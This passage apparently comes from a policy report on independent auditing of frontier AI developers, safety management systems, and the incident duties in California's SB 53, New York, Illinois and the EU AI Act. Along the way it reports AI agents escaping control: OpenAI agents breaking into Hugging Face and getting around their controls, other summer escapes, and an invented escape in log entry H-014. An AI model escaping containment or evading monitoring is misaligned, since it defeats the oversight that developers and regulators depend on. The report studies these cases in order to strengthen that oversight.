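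Five days before that review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement. Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR would publish its risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

The fullest results came on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) together with a review of the August report's section on automated research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic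 could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

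A compliance check would probably have passed the public statement. But Anthropic's threshold depends on a doubling in the rate of progress, and readers could not tell from the statement how close Anthropic's own estimate was to that. Only a reviewer who could compare the two versions could have noticed the problem.

Most of the METR team believed that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

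METR also relied on evidence it could not publish. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. A reader with only the public evidence could reasonably conclude that progress had barely sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled, and has to trust METR to narrow the range.

Anthropic had a legitimate reason for the redactions, because publishing details of how to speed up AI research could increase the risk under review. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic decided what to remove. METR partly compensated by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report but wants the US Congress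 to see the full version. A second team with no connection to METR could also examine the same private evidence and publish whether it agrees.

Timing is another weakness. METR published its review of the August report twelve weeks after the report came out, when the models it covered were almost four months old. Ajeya Cotra read the newer assessment as showing that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration", and Anthropic made its own announcement five days after METR published.

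METR also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and reported in October 2026 that the monitoring had gaps. OpenAI has since closed some of them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some plants to a new system, in which the researchers allocated the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't isolate the effect of payment.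 But the auditors in both groups came from the same profession, which suggests that the arrangements matter more than the auditors' characters.

METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve each reviewer. These are good rules, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access, and a company that dislikes a review can invite a more agreeable reviewer next time.

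Brundage and colleagues would counter this with standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose a body to check the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the accountants of US public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

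Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a less independent body, which they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the work on 15 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

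*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned body that would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how it would enforce the standards. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

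*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the plan by 李, adds that the first assessments would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear that the standards would become a barrier to competitors. The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder and head of METR, who co-wrote the October review of Anthropic's report, although the organisers had not formally approached everyone on their list. Her experience would be valuable, but a body that certifies auditors should not let her take part in decisions about METR or rival auditors.

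Shared standards would still be better than letting every company define a serious incident for itself, as happens now. The authority's ability to restrain its founders will depend on who appoints its board, whether it can publish findings that a member dislikes, and what happens to a member that ignores its findings.

### Whether safety management systems prevent accidents

Auditing a safety management system is of little use if the system does not make anyone safer. The evidence that such systems work is encouraging but thin. In 2007, Lynda Robson and colleagues at the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto published a systematic review of systems for managing workplace health and safety. They searched eight databases and found 23 relevant articles, of which 13 met their quality standards. They rated only one of the 13 as high quality. The results were mostly favourable, with some studies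 finding no effect and none finding harm, but the reviewers judged the evidence too weak to recommend for or against such systems.

In 2012, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau reviewed research on safety management systems in high-risk industries and also found few good studies. It could not tell which parts of a system matter most, though commitment from managers and good communication about safety seemed to affect people's attitudes.

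A later study with more data found that among large South Korean construction companies with certified systems, the accident rate fell by 67% between 2006 and 2011, but the rate of fatal accidents fell by only about 10%. The study had no proper comparison group, and the larger fall in the overall rate may partly reflect underreporting, since minor accidents are easier to hide than deaths.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) matched American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, an international standard for safety management, with similar uncertified workplaces. The certified workplaces already had fewer injuries before certification, so a simple comparison would have overstated the standard's effect. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell by about a further 20%. This is probably the best evidence that safety management systems do some good, although workplaces may make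 other improvements at the same time as they seek certification.

The evidence that outside inspection helps is stronger. California's safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, and Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared them with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% in the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The government inspectors could impose fines, so a friendly review by invitation may achieve less.

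This evidence concerns injuries that happen often enough to measure. AI companies' frameworks mostly address catastrophes that have never happened, and reducing small accidents does not necessarily make catastrophes less likely. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a fall in customer complaints as evidence that its agents will not escape.

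A safety management system probably reduces a developer's ordinary failures by a useful amount, but its effect on catastrophes is unknown. The likely benefit is enough to justify the parts that take less effort, such as a hazard log, named owners and rules for stopping a test, but having the system does not justify accepting a greater risk.

### Paper safety

Critics argue that safety management systems mainly produce documents, which auditors then check without making anyone safer. Feakins and colleagues fear this "paper safety" in AI, and the loss of the Nimrod aircraft showed that it can lead to disaster. Audits can make the problem worse. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) studied more than 300 corrective actions that followed safety audits and found that most dealt with paperwork and few with serious hazards. SaferAI's scores for AI companies' frameworks also need careful reading because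 they are based on documents, and a company could raise its score without changing how anyone works.

Filling in forms takes time that engineers could spend testing the monitor, and a thick file can also discourage people from asking whether the product is safe.

Defenders can reply that these are faults of bad systems, and that companies without records have the same problems but cannot see them. This has some merit, since OpenAI could reconstruct its missed warnings about the Hugging Face break-in because it had kept records of alerts and decisions. But defenders cannot excuse every failure this way, because a method that goes wrong whenever people are busy or under pressure is a poor one for an AI company.

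A better reply is to change what counts as evidence. Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod inquiry, wanted safety cases to be shorter and written in-house by people who know the system. Auditors can test controls before reading about them, and ask only for documents that someone uses to make a decision. In the M-24 example, the timed test takes a few minutes and shows more than a long description of the monitor would. A company can also abolish any form if nobody can name something they did differently last year because of it.

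Some paperwork is still worth keeping. A signed risk acceptance takes one line and stops a manager from claiming later that nobody knew about the risk. A hazard log costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so a developer that finds its log burdensome has probably filled it with the wrong things.

### Signs that a system is decaying

A safety management system usually decays gradually, and the board can watch for it between audits. The most useful signs are things that staff can count without writing a new report:

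- Overdue actions are getting older, particularly those for the most severe hazards.
- Staff have closed hazards without a test result or other evidence that the measures work.
- A risk acceptance has expired, and the activity it covered is still going on.
- The product has changed several times, but nobody has added a hazard to the log.
- Reports of near misses have fallen while use of the model has grown.
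- Reviewers have approved every proposed change for months without asking for alterations.
- The same finding appears in two audits running.
- Temporary exceptions, such as a filter that somebody turned off for one experiment, have no end date.
- Audit findings concern only missing signatures and formatting.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. The number of near misses may have fallen because a new control works, and a run of approvals may mean that teams now prepare their proposals better. The board should treat each sign as a reason to look at some actual cases.

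Managers can also improve the numbers without improving safety. Suppose a company has 40 overdue actions in June and 25 in September. If staff closed the 20 easiest and five new ones became overdue, the 20 hardest are still open and three months older. The board should ask for the age of the oldest actions on severe hazards as well as the total. It should also avoid paying bonuses for a low count, because managers can lower the count most easily by not recording actions.

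## What the law requires

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. EU law goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce those models' risks, whatever their frameworks contain.

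### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first state law on potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The act (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes later retraining, so a company can exceed the threshold by improving an older model. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

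California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or escapes control. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, response to incidents and handling of risks from internal use. METR had already found thresholds, tests and matching safeguards in every company policy it studied in 2024, so the law mostly made existing practice compulsory.

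SB 53 does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls this a very light-touch approach that relies on transparency. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework would therefore have been lawful under SB 53, even if people had relied on the earlier promise.

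When a large developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can publish these in a system card. But the developer decides when a modification is substantial, and explains its method in its own framework. The invented company from earlier sections probably wouldn't have to publish anything if it installed a cheaper filter or let its assistant send email without approval, because neither change modifies the model itself.

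The law is stronger on internal deployment. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot see these summaries, but they let the office learn about a dangerous model before anyone outside the company uses it.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

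- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

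The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These definitions leave out most of the incidents a developer could learn from. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the fourth definition could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is debatable whether they did so by deceiving OpenAI. The invented escape in log entry H-014, which lasted six minutes and reached one employee's computer, would almost certainly not count. The deadline also runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly gets longer to report. Anthropic took seven months to discover its January 2026 incident.

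SB 53 also protects employees whose work concerns these risks. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to report dangers, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. Google now needs such a channel, but its framework does not describe one.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a company fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement about its safety practices, or breaks its own framework. For even the smallest company in the "large" group, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue. That is too small to deter these companies by itself, but a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise might.

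### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was originally stricter than California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that a later amendment defined large developers by revenue, as California does.

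Two differences remain important. Developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If developers find a gap in the definitions, the office may be able to close it without waiting for the legislature. A levy on large developers will fund this oversight. The fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in earlier drafts, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

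Illinois is the first state to require audits. Each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The auditors will check whether each company follows its own published framework, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes. Because the audit tests compliance with that framework, a developer with a lenient one could pass every year. The developer also hires the auditor, an arrangement that led to many false readings in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Anthropic already commissions a similar check about once a year, so the main change for it will be that the checks become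 mandatory. The change is much bigger for companies that have never allowed an outside review.

### Making SB 53 work

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law mainly as a way of collecting evidence. Regulating too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives the state some means of checking it. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they do not make the report wrong.

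The report identifies three early choices that will shape the law's effect: which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

The law can miss dangerous models because it uses computing power and revenue as substitutes for danger. A well-funded company with an extremely capable model but few customers could stay below $500 million in revenue and never have to publish a framework. Another company might train a capable model on a larger model's answers and stay below 10²⁶ operations. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

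The law penalises companies for breaking their frameworks, so making detailed commitments is risky for them. Lawyers will therefore tend to recommend promising "appropriate monitoring" rather than a specific time limit that an auditor could check. California could counter this by publishing examples of frameworks that are too vague to comply with the law.

Sorting the reports requires skills that an emergency office has had little reason to acquire. Anyone may report an incident, so the office may have to pick out one urgent report, such as a brief, technical account of a model that evaded its monitors, from hundreds of complaints about rude chatbots. The Carnegie report also recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the organisations that test models.

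Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency is not enough, although it accepts that SB 53 holds developers to their own commitments. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Rapid change is a good argument against writing test scores or filter designs into a statute, but a much weaker one against requiring a named person to accept each serious risk, because that practice has outlasted many generations of technology in other industries.

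California's government now favours stronger rules. After the summer's escapes, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) made the case for further action, and the state published proposals on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and use, widen incident reporting, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom had already signed two laws, one on independent organisations that verify safety and another creating a register of AI auditors. The other proposals are not yet law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry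 practice had passed, and that the US government wants a federal law to override state laws.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025.

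The EU AI Act describes the duties in a few lines. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies may show that they comply with the Act by following the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

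Under this chapter, a company must look for systemic risks, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, add safeguards and repeat the process as necessary. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also search for other risks, so the code relies less on a fixed list than most company frameworks do. The company must define unacceptable levels of risk in advance, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and assign responsibility for managing and overseeing the risks, even if its public framework names nobody.

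Before releasing a model, the company prepares a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report gives the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. OpenAI's promise to record these conditions follows the code, so the other companies that signed the chapter have made the same commitment.

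The code also has the best rule on change control in any of these systems. A company must update the report when something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risk, the same test that OpenAI uses in its governance framework. The code's examples include retraining, new tools, more computing power for each answer, serious incidents and near misses. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. The invented company would almost certainly have to complete a new assessment before letting its assistant send email without approval. Companies must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

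The deadline for a first report of a serious incident depends on the harm:

| Incident | Days after the company learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

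The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under these rules, the break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as a cybersecurity breach even though nobody was hurt. The code is also better suited than SB 53 to learning from incidents, because it requires the company to look for root causes and failed safeguards.

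The EU's AI Office receives the full model report, but the company must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In California, the public gets the summaries, but no official routinely sees the full assessment.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to add safeguards or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must give access to their models and how they can respond to preliminary findings. Staffing may limit how often the Commission uses these powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports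 that 40 staff work on AI safety. They have to cover every major developer.

### The Commission's questions and the research exemption

On 9 October 2026 the European Commission held a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's escapes. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

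The AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about much of what an auditor of a safety management system would check, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* reports that the requests also covered protection against theft, outside evaluators' access, what companies do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release.

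It is unclear whether the Act applies to the escapes. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not cover testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but can do so if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports both arguments. It adds that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

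Scannell seems right about the wording of the exemption. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for temporary trials that gather data on a system's intended use, and an accidental escape is not such a trial. The Commission has a better argument in the Act's requirement that developers of the most capable models assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This duty would achieve little if it excluded everything that happened before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission may rely on this duty. A company could still reply that the duty covers only models it goes on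 to sell.

If the Commission can act only after an escape, it can punish a company for a badly built test environment but cannot make the company fix it beforehand. SB 53 avoids this problem by explicitly covering internal use, although it requires only descriptions and summaries. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and had not found that either had broken the law. Formal proceedings could open in December or January.

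### The duties by task, and the missing hazard log

The table covers large developers and assumes that they follow the EU's code.

| Task | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Document** | Publish and follow a framework | Similar duty, from 2027 in New York and 2028 in Illinois | Give the AI Office a framework and a report on each model |
| **Assess changes** | Publish summaries for a substantially modified model; the company defines "substantially" | Laws modelled largely on California's | Update the model report if a change undermines the reasons for accepting the risk |
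| **Report incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New York: 72 hours. Illinois: also required | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Keep records** | Keep the unredacted text of redacted documents for five years. **No hazard log required** | **No hazard log required** | Keep incident records for five years and technical records for ten. **No hazard log required** |
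| **Admit auditors** | Describe any use of outside assessors | Illinois: yearly compliance audit from 2028. New York: no audit | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission may also examine models |

The EU's code comes closest to requiring a hazard log, because companies must keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessments. But they may keep this information in different places and compile it only when the AI Office asks. A company could comply with records scattered across emails, test reports and minutes, yet be unable to tell its staff which measures against a hazard are currently working.

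A developer has practical reasons to keep a log anyway. One set of entries could supply the quarterly summary for California, the model report for the AI Office and the evidence for an Illinois auditor. Staff could also use the log to find contradictions between these documents before a regulator does. A frank entry might become evidence against the company, which may worry its lawyers. However, SB 53 excuses a false statement made in good faith if it was reasonable at the time, and a dated entry that records what staff knew is some of the best evidence for that defence.

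### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government has also acted outside all these systems. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) contrasts this with an executive order from the same month, which had requested voluntary early access to companies' models and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

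A company facing an EU fine can see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings. An export control order can take effect much faster, and a developer cannot prepare for it by complying with its own framework. A withdrawal plan written only for technical faults may assume that the company can choose the date, keep some customers connected or move everyone to its next-best model. The plan should also cover an order to withdraw its two best models at once, including which older version each customer would use and who would tell the customer.
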